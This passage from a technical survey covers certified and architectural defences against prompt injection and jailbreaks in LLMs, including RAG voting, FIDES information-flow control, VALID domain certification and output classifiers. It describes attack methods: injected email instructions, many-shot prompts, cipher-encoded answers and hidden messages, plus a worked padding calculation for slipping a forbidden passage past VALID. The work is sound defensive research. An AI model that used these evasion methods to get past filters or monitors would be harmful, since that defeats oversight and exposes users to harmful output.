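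The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on the model and the task. With GPT-3.5 and the keyword method, accuracy on short news answers fell from 65% to 56%, and the score for biographies fell from 77 to 59. In tests with Mistral 7B, answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence as without it.

Replacing a passage does more damage than injecting one, as in the Canberra example. For Mistral 7B, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71% against one injected passage and 59% against one modified passage. With five hostile passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero.

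### Removing suspicious documents first

Later methods filter the documents and then let the model read the remaining ones together. *ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), also has the model answer from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents.

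The table compares the methods on GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt injection in one of ten documents. The news figures are percentages, and the biography figures are scores out of 100. These are test results rather than certified ones.

| Method | News, no attack | News, attack in top document | News, attack in last document | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack in top document | Biographies, attack in last document |
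|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no ordinary accuracy, but its guarantee is weaker. With a perfect contradiction checker, the system keeps exactly the harmless documents as long as they are in the majority. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the system is likely to exclude all hostile documents if there are enough documents, at most a fifth of them are hostile, and the checker's errors are rare enough. With m harmless documents, the probability that the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them must be below 1/(2m). This limit is about 6% for eight harmless documents and 1% for 40, so the checker has to be more accurate when there are more documents. Their checker gets about 9%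 of cases wrong on an ordinary benchmark and 30% on a deliberately hard one, although these benchmarks don't measure exactly the error rates in the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that hostile documents usually produce answers that contradict those from harmless documents. An attacker might write a document that produces the normal answer when the model reads it alone and changes the answer only when the model reads it with others. If that document passes the filter, the model reads all of it together with the rest, so its length matters again.

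*RAGSentinel*, by Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), compares how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and removes the outliers. It provably keeps only harmless documents if they are the majority and every hostile document's effect differs enough from theirs. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document meets the second condition, and they assume that the attacker has no access to the separate model. As with SmoothLLM, the guarantee holds only if attacks behave as assumed.

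### Answers that need several documents

Some questions can't be answered from any single document. To find out how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when it opened, the model may need one page about the building and another about the architect. If it reads each page separately, it abstains in every vote.

The system could let the model answer from every pair of documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs, and only one pair contains both pages needed for the correct answer. But a single hostile document is in nine pairs and could control all nine answers, so the correct answer would lose by 9 votes to 1, with 35 abstentions.

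*PRA-RAG*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), works with combinations of documents and requires more than half of the combinations to be free of hostile text. With ten documents, this condition allows up to four hostile documents if the method uses single documents, two if it uses pairs, and one if it uses groups of three. The method converts each combination into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds one close to the majority. Its theorem limits how far hostile documents can move the result, but a small movement might still change the model's answer. When 20% of the retrieved texts in one dataset were hostile, the attack succeeded in 1% of cases and accuracy was 71%. Tan and colleagues designed the method mainly to counter false information rather than prompt injection.

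RobustRAG can also group passages, but this helps only if the passages needed for an answer end up in the same group. Its developers suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and protecting each answer. But *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an error in one step can affect later ones. If the attacker changes the name of the architect, the next search will be for the wrong person. The final answer can therefore be certified only if every step is certified. If 34% of steps are certified, and the steps are independent, about 12% of two-step questions would be certified.

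### Why voting does not stop a many-shot prompt

The attacker wrote all 256 dialogues in the many-shot prompt. If a defender treated them as separate documents and had the model answer the final request once with each, there would be no harmless majority to protect. The attacker also wrote the request, which would be included every time, whereas the question in the Canberra example came from a user who wanted a correct answer.

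Splitting the prompt might still weaken the attack, because each copy would contain only one example dialogue, and Claude 2.0 refused nearly all harmful requests after four or fewer examples. No proof guarantees this benefit, which would come from shortening the prompt. The attacker could respond by putting a complete short jailbreak into every dialogue.

### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

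Voting also doesn't help an agent that has to act on a single email. Another approach lets the model read the hostile text but restricts the actions that can follow. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL writes the plan for a task as a program in restricted Python. A layer outside the model then checks each tool call, taking into account where the data came from.

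FIDES is a similar design from Microsoft, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a manager. FIDES can do this as follows:

1. The planner, a model that has seen only the user's request and the developer's instructions, calls the tool that reads emails.
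2. The system stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the contents. The system stores the summary in another variable.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool, with the manager as recipient and the second variable as the message.

Suppose one email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The planner never reads the instruction, and the second model may try to obey it but can't send anything. This holds whether the instruction is one sentence or follows 100,000 tokens of example dialogues.

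Some tasks require the planner to read untrusted text, so FIDES also gives every piece of data labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and another lists the people who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Before each tool call, a program outside the model applies rules such as these:

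- An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- A message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

Labels of this kind have the same property as monotone detectors. In *APPA* (2026), another agent design, adding data can make a label stricter but never relax it, so no amount of extra text can turn an untrusted context into a trusted one.

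In other tasks, the right action depends on what the untrusted text contains. For example, the planner should create a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering "yes" or "no" and let the planner see that answer. The email then influences the plan by one bit, however long it is. But each question adds another bit, so if an agent asks 20 of them about hostile text, the attacker may be able to choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers.

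### Task success with and without the checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. Against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES without its rule checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks none did. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded three successes with the checks on. After inspecting such cases by hand, Costa and colleagues excluded those where the system had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had changed only text.

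The table shows the percentage of tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking. The averages give each setting equal weight.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
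| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Full protection therefore lowered task completion by about 34 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the "modest loss in utility" the paper describes. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and newer models should do better. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES with checks completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Without checks, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3 points behind an ordinary o1 agent.

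A better model can't recover all of the loss, because the rules forbid some of the tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behavior that prompt injections exploit. In over 40% of tasks in both banking and Slack, the right actions depended on data the agent had to read. Restricting the second model to yes-or-no answers, which the tested version didn't do, might have made some of these tasks possible.

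Labels can also become too strict to be useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. The system then has to block nearly everything or ignore the labels.

### What can still go wrong

The guarantee rules out certain actions but doesn't cover what the model writes. In the email example, a hostile email could make the second model produce an empty or false summary, which the agent would send to the manager in the user's name. A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues also treat answers to the user as harmless by default, so the rules don't check them.

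An agent's choices can also leak secrets. If an agent sends a message only when a confidential file contains a certain word, anyone who sees the message learns something about the file. FIDES blocks direct copying of confidential data but not this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues consider blocking both too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such leaks can be efficient, and develops a programming language whose guarantee covers them.

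Labels also have to follow the data everywhere. *Ghost in the Agent*, by Cai and Wen (2026), describes how untrusted text can influence an agent through paraphrases, decisions and memories from earlier sessions. On their benchmark of 400 scenarios, their tool NeuroTaint traced this influence substantially better than FIDES. But NeuroTaint analyses an agent's records afterwards, so it finds problems instead of preventing them.

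A correct proof that an agent follows its rules also doesn't prevent unsafe actions that the rules don't cover. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) has a proof checker approve each action before an agent can carry it out. In a test on a simulated file system, the checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that the checker missed got through because the declared rules didn't cover them.

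### A hostile document and a hostile user

RobustRAG and FIDES both assume that the user's request is genuine. The table shows how the protection depends on where the hostile text comes from.

| Source of the hostile text | Voting over documents | Restrictions on actions |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten retrieved web pages | The correct answer survives if it has a large enough lead | Forbidden actions stay blocked |
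| An email that the user wants summarized | No protection, as there are no other documents to outvote it | Forbidden actions stay blocked, but the summary may be false |
| A web page that the user pastes into the request | No protection | Protection only if the system labels the pasted text as untrusted |
| A many-shot prompt from the user | No protection | Only rules that apply to trusted requests too |

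The last row matters most for jailbreaks because FIDES normally labels the user's message as trusted. A many-shot prompt from the user therefore counts as a legitimate request, and the planner may follow it.

Rules that don't depend on trust still apply. An agent without access to a payment tool can't make a payment, whatever the user writes and however long the prompt is. A program that rejects every transfer above a fixed amount gives the same kind of guarantee. But most jailbreaks aim to make the model write something harmful, such as instructions for forging a passport. The model needs no tools to do that, so restricting tools doesn't prevent it.

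## Can a limit on the model's output hold for every possible prompt?

A guarantee against harmful text has to apply to the text itself. A program can check each finished answer before the user receives it. If the program never reads the prompt, a many-shot prompt can influence the check only through the model's answer.

Emde and colleagues designed a check of this kind for chatbots with a narrow purpose. In their example, a user gets a health service's medical chatbot to explain tax fraud by adding a string of odd characters to the request. Their guarantee, domain certification, covers a set of unwanted answers. Each of these answers has an atomic certificate, an upper limit on its probability that holds for every prompt.

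### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. The main model L is a capable general one. The guide model G is much smaller, and its developers train it from scratch on permitted text only. For a prompt x, VALID works as follows:

1. The main model proposes an answer y with N tokens.
2. The program calculates L(y|x), the probability of y under the main model after this prompt, and G(y), its probability under the guide with no prompt at all.
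3. The program releases y if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) / N ≤ k, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise the main model proposes another answer. After T failed tries, the chatbot declines to answer.

The log ratio is divided by N because it grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of a medical answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The log ratio is then 1 per token for the medical answer and 3.3 for the off-topic one. Without the division, a ten-token medical answer would score 10 and a two-token off-topic answer only 6.6, so no single threshold would separate the two kinds.

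The proof is short. On any one try, the main model proposes y with probability L(y|x). If y fails the check, the chatbot can't release it after this prompt. If y passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Either way, one try releases y with at most that probability, and there are at most T tries, so

P(chatbot releases y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x.

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the limit is the same for a six-word request and a prompt that fills a 2-million-token context window.

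An attacker whose answer keeps failing VALID's check has to find a prompt that makes the main model less likely to propose that answer. Suppose T is 1 and the limit for the sentence "The cow drinks milk" is 1%. If the prompt tells the model to repeat the sentence, the model is almost certain to propose it, and VALID rejects it every time. If the prompt is "Which animal drinks milk?", the model might propose the sentence with a probability of 0.5%, which is below the limit, so VALID accepts it.

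Unlike certificates based on sampled prompts, the limit also holds against attackers who learn from earlier attempts. If the probability of releasing y is at most ε for every prompt, then the probability of releasing it at least once in n attempts is at most n·ε, however the attacker chooses the prompts. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰, a million attempts have at most a 0.01% chance of releasing y.

### When the bound is useful

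How useful the bound is depends on how improbable the answer is under the guide. In the medical experiments, k = 5.35 gave the best separation, rejecting 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of on-topic ones. With this k, the factor 2^(kN) is 2^267.5 for a 50-token answer and a single try.

If the guide gives each token a probability of 2⁻¹², G(y) is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ and the bound is 2^(−332.5), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If it gives each token 2⁻⁵, G(y) is 2⁻²⁵⁰ and the bound is 2^17.5, or about 185,000. The second bound restricts nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. The table gives the bound for other lengths.

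| Guide's probability per token | 10-token answer | 50-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² (1 in 4,096) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 2⁻⁶ (1 in 64) | 1.1% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁹ |
| 2⁻⁵ (1 in 32) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The change comes at 2^(−5.35), or about 1 in 41, below which longer answers have tighter bounds. Above that threshold, VALID can't reject the answer, because the log ratio per token stays under 5.35 even when the main model is completely certain of every word.

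### Results on narrow domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical chatbot, they used Llama-3-8B as the main model and trained a guide with 184 million parameters on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research. The off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset.

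With k set to reject 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic answers in all three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. A bound this small is weak evidence by itself, because any exact wording of a long answer is improbable. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a 50-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. A better measure compares the bound with the main model's probability for the same answer after an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the bound was lower than that probability by a median factor of about 10²⁴, and by a factor of at least a million for 99% of off-topic answers.

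Tighter bounds reduced accuracy. Without VALID, Llama-3-8B answered 73.4% of the PubMedQA test questions correctly. When every off-topic answer in the test set had to have a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the dataset's own written answer, so these scores don't measure the answers the model would write for a user.

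On medical questions from MMLU, the score was 14.1% at a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% at a bound of 1, which restricts nothing. Emde and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between MMLU and the guide's training text. The guide's permitted domain evidently depends on writing style as well as subject, so a developer would need to train the guide on text that resembles the chatbot's real answers.

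Allowing VALID five tries instead of one roughly halved the share of on-topic requests it rejected, while making the bound only five times larger. Extra tries help only if the main model's answers vary from one try to the next.

### Answers that a guide misjudges

The guide's greatest strength is that it doesn't use the prompt, but this also means it can't take an answer's context into account. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to "How often should I shower?", but a guide for tax advice gives it the same probability in both cases. The problem is worst for short replies. "Yes" is common in any domain, so the bound on it is useless, and an attacker can learn a good deal from a series of yes-or-no questions. The medical analysis concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens.

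A small guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. Emde and colleagues therefore expect VALID to keep a chatbot on its permitted subject, but not to make its answers on that subject safe. A medical chatbot could still advise a dangerous dose of a drug, because the advice would look like medical text.

An attacker can also make the main model copy text that the guide scores highly. The paper's example is a prompt that tells the model to repeat a string and then explain how to build a bomb. The paper describes such an attack as difficult, because the attacker doesn't know the guide and learns only whether an answer passed. It adds that the guide has never learned about bombs and so is very unlikely to produce usable instructions, although the main model writes the answer and the guide only scores it.

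A calculation, which is not theirs, shows how padding could work. Take a forbidden passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 2⁻¹² under the guide, and suppose a jailbreak makes the main model certain to write it. The log ratio is 600, or 12 per token, so VALID rejects the passage. Now let the answer begin with 77 tokens of routine medical text that the main model copies with certainty and to which the guide gives a probability of one half each. If the guide's probabilities for the forbidden passage stay the same, the average becomes

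(600 + 77) / 127 ≈ 5.33,

which is below 5.35. VALID releases the whole answer, including the forbidden passage. The theorem still holds, because the padded answer is a different answer and its bound is above 1. Suitable padding may not be hard to find, since strings that repeat the same few words had some of the highest probabilities under both models in the news experiment.

Checking every stretch of 50 tokens separately would catch this attack, but it would also reject a good answer because of one unusual sentence. The published experiments with VALID used ordinary prompts from datasets, so they don't show how well it withstands a determined attacker.

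A more basic problem is that a general assistant has no narrow permitted domain. Its guide would have to learn from chemistry, crime novels, computer code and nearly everything else people legitimately ask about. Such a guide might give fluent English an average probability of 2⁻⁴ per token, whether or not the text is harmful. With k = 5.35, VALID could then reject hardly anything. Lowering k would make it reject harmful and harmless answers alike, unless the guide gave harmful text clearly lower probabilities.

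### One wording and all wordings

Even a bound of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on each answer may not limit the total. If every 50-token answer in a forbidden set has the bound 2^(−332.5), and the set contains 2^(7N) = 2³⁵⁰ answers, the bounds add up to

2³⁵⁰ · 2^(−332.5) = 2^17.5,

which is again about 185,000. A set of this size allows 128 choices at each of the 50 positions. That is a lot for paraphrases of one set of instructions, but a ban on everything off-topic would cover far more.

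The guide's total probability of writing any of these answers is 2³⁵⁰ · 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁵. VALID multiplies this by 2^(5.35 × 50), which pushes the bound above 1 and makes it useless. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the sum over all forbidden answers, and they report the largest single bound in a test set instead.

A fixed cap on the log ratio of the whole answer would solve this. With a cap of 100, the bound for the whole set would be 2¹⁰⁰ · 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁵. But a 50-token answer could then average at most 2 per token. Useful answers contain names and details that depend on the question, and a guide without access to the question can't predict them, so many good answers would exceed the cap.

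Another way to estimate the total probability of harm is to sample answers and have a judge decide whether each one is harmful, whatever its wording. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a guardrail model as the judge and gives a high-confidence upper limit on risk for a chosen way of generating answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* bounds the probability of harm only for a single given prompt.

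### Reference models that read the prompt

VALID adapts an idea from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), a paper on keeping a model from reproducing works in its training data. They divide the data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a reference model on each half. For each work, one of the two models was trained without it.

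A third model p then proposes answers, and the program releases y only if p(y|x) is at most 2^k times its probability under each reference. If p has memorized a novel, the reference that never had access to the novel gives that text an extremely low probability, and the program rejects it. Here k is an allowance for the whole answer, so the bound extends to any set E of answers, such as everything that closely resembles the novel:

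P(E|x) ≤ (2^k / ν(x)) · safe(E|x).

Here safe(E|x) is the total probability that the reference without access assigns to the set E, and ν(x) is the share of proposals that pass. The program draws proposals until one passes, so a prompt that makes nearly every proposal fail weakens the bound. VALID avoids this by stopping after T proposals.

Unlike a guide model, the references take the prompt as input. They can therefore predict a good answer much better, so the allowance can be smaller. But a prompt can also raise safe(E|x). If a user pastes a copyrighted text and asks for a copy, all three models will produce one. Vyas and colleagues find this acceptable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. The equivalent is not acceptable for a safety guarantee, because a many-shot prompt that works on the references raises the limit along with the risk.

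*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that the definition is insufficient even for copyright, since a model can meet it and still enable verbatim copying. The paper also notes that the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit during generation. At each token, the method mixes the probabilities of a capable model and a reference model trained on openly licensed text, moving as close to the capable model as a budget allows. Tokens on which the two models agree use little of the budget, leaving more for later tokens. The method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the capable model and the reference. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a much smaller reference, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

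Their main guarantee limits the average log ratio rather than the largest one, which makes it much weaker for rare events. Suppose the budget is 20 bits and the reference gives a set a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁰. A limit on the largest log ratio keeps the set's probability below 2⁻²³⁰, while a limit on the average only keeps it below about 8%. In the work of He and colleagues, the total budget is also proportional to the maximum answer length, so long answers get a large allowance, as they do in VALID.

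*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines several models without knowing which ones are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and samples an answer from it. It is more likely to accept the answer if even the models that give it the lowest probabilities still give it a fairly high one. If it rejects R answers in a row, it abstains. For any set of unsafe answers, the algorithm's risk of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 4, the limit is four in a million, even if an adversary built the third model.

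The limit holds for every wording of a prompt and doesn't require anyone to define the unsafe set in advance. But if a jailbreak raises the risk of both safe models to 50%, the limit becomes 4 × 0.5 = 2, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which an adversary plants in particular models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. The first many-shot experiments, with models from four companies, support the concern that jailbreaks work across models.

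The method also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same answers. In free text, the overlap between the models' probabilities can shrink exponentially with length, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain on long outputs. It suits yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers better. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes from the decision any models that seem unsafe for a given task, and proves that the developer can control the risk threshold.

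### Answers in code

An ordinary output filter labels the answer without comparing probabilities. If the filter never reads the prompt, no prompt of any length can get a flagged answer through to the user. Attackers therefore need an answer that is useful to them and that the filter passes.

A user can get around a limit on the model's output by asking for the answer in code. If the model moves every letter three places along the alphabet, "passport" becomes "sdvvsruw", which the user can turn back. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove a general result about this problem in *LLM Censorship*. If a filter permits some answers and forbids others, some reversible code turns a forbidden answer into a permitted one. When the model can apply any code on request and the user may know how to reverse it, the permitted answer can carry the same content as the forbidden one, so the filter should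 forbid it too. The same argument applies to every permitted answer, so a filter that judges meaning from the answer alone must permit everything or forbid everything.

This result holds for answers of limited length, but its assumptions are strong. An attacker who doesn't know the forbidden answer can't design a code that turns it into a chosen harmless sentence. Such an attacker has to use a general code, and the output of a simple cipher looks like gibberish. A filter can reject gibberish, and so can VALID, because a guide trained on medical text gives gibberish a very low probability.

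Hiding a message in ordinary text is harder to stop. The model could encode one bit in each sentence by choosing between two harmless phrasings. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that some hidden messages cannot be detected from the output alone. In their demonstration with images, a decoder recovered a hidden 67-bit number from each of the 150 images that contained one.

VALID limits how much hidden information an answer can carry. With k = 5.35 and one try, its bound for a 50-token answer is about 268 bits, enough for roughly 50 letters in a simple five-bit code. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so a user can get more hidden information by asking for more answers.

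Harm can also come from a combination of answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who requests the parts of a piece of ransomware in separate conversations and then assembles them. Each part is a harmless function, so even a perfect filter would pass it. A limit on each answer therefore doesn't cover the assembled program.

They see one way around the encoding problem, which is to let the model choose only from answers that people have approved in advance. No prompt can then produce an unexpected text, but the chatbot can't write anything new. The choice can still carry information, since picking one of 1,000 answers conveys about 10 bits, but an attacker would learn little from a well-chosen list.

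*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats the forbidden answers as a fixed set of texts, regardless of what the user can decode. It proves that if a model can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No algorithm can decide this for a rule such as "never output a program that does harm when someone runs it", so a filter that blocks every text forbidden by such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

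If answers have a maximum length, the forbidden set is finite, so a complete list of its members would in principle make an exact filter possible. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, so a filter could still be very accurate in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a certain output.

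### Output classifiers in use

Companies already use output classifiers, but these have no certificates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer, two-stage version. A small classifier reads Claude's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and Claude's answers. The system adds about 1% to the computation.

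*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newer system refuses 0.05% of requests in real use. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no single attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This result does not rule out an attack that obtained such answers to seven of the questions.

This design gives up the independence from the prompt that VALID's proof requires. Reading both sides of a conversation helps the classifier recognize an encoded answer when the user has explained the encoding in the prompt. But the classifier must then also process everything else the attacker wrote, which can include thousands of tokens intended to mislead it.
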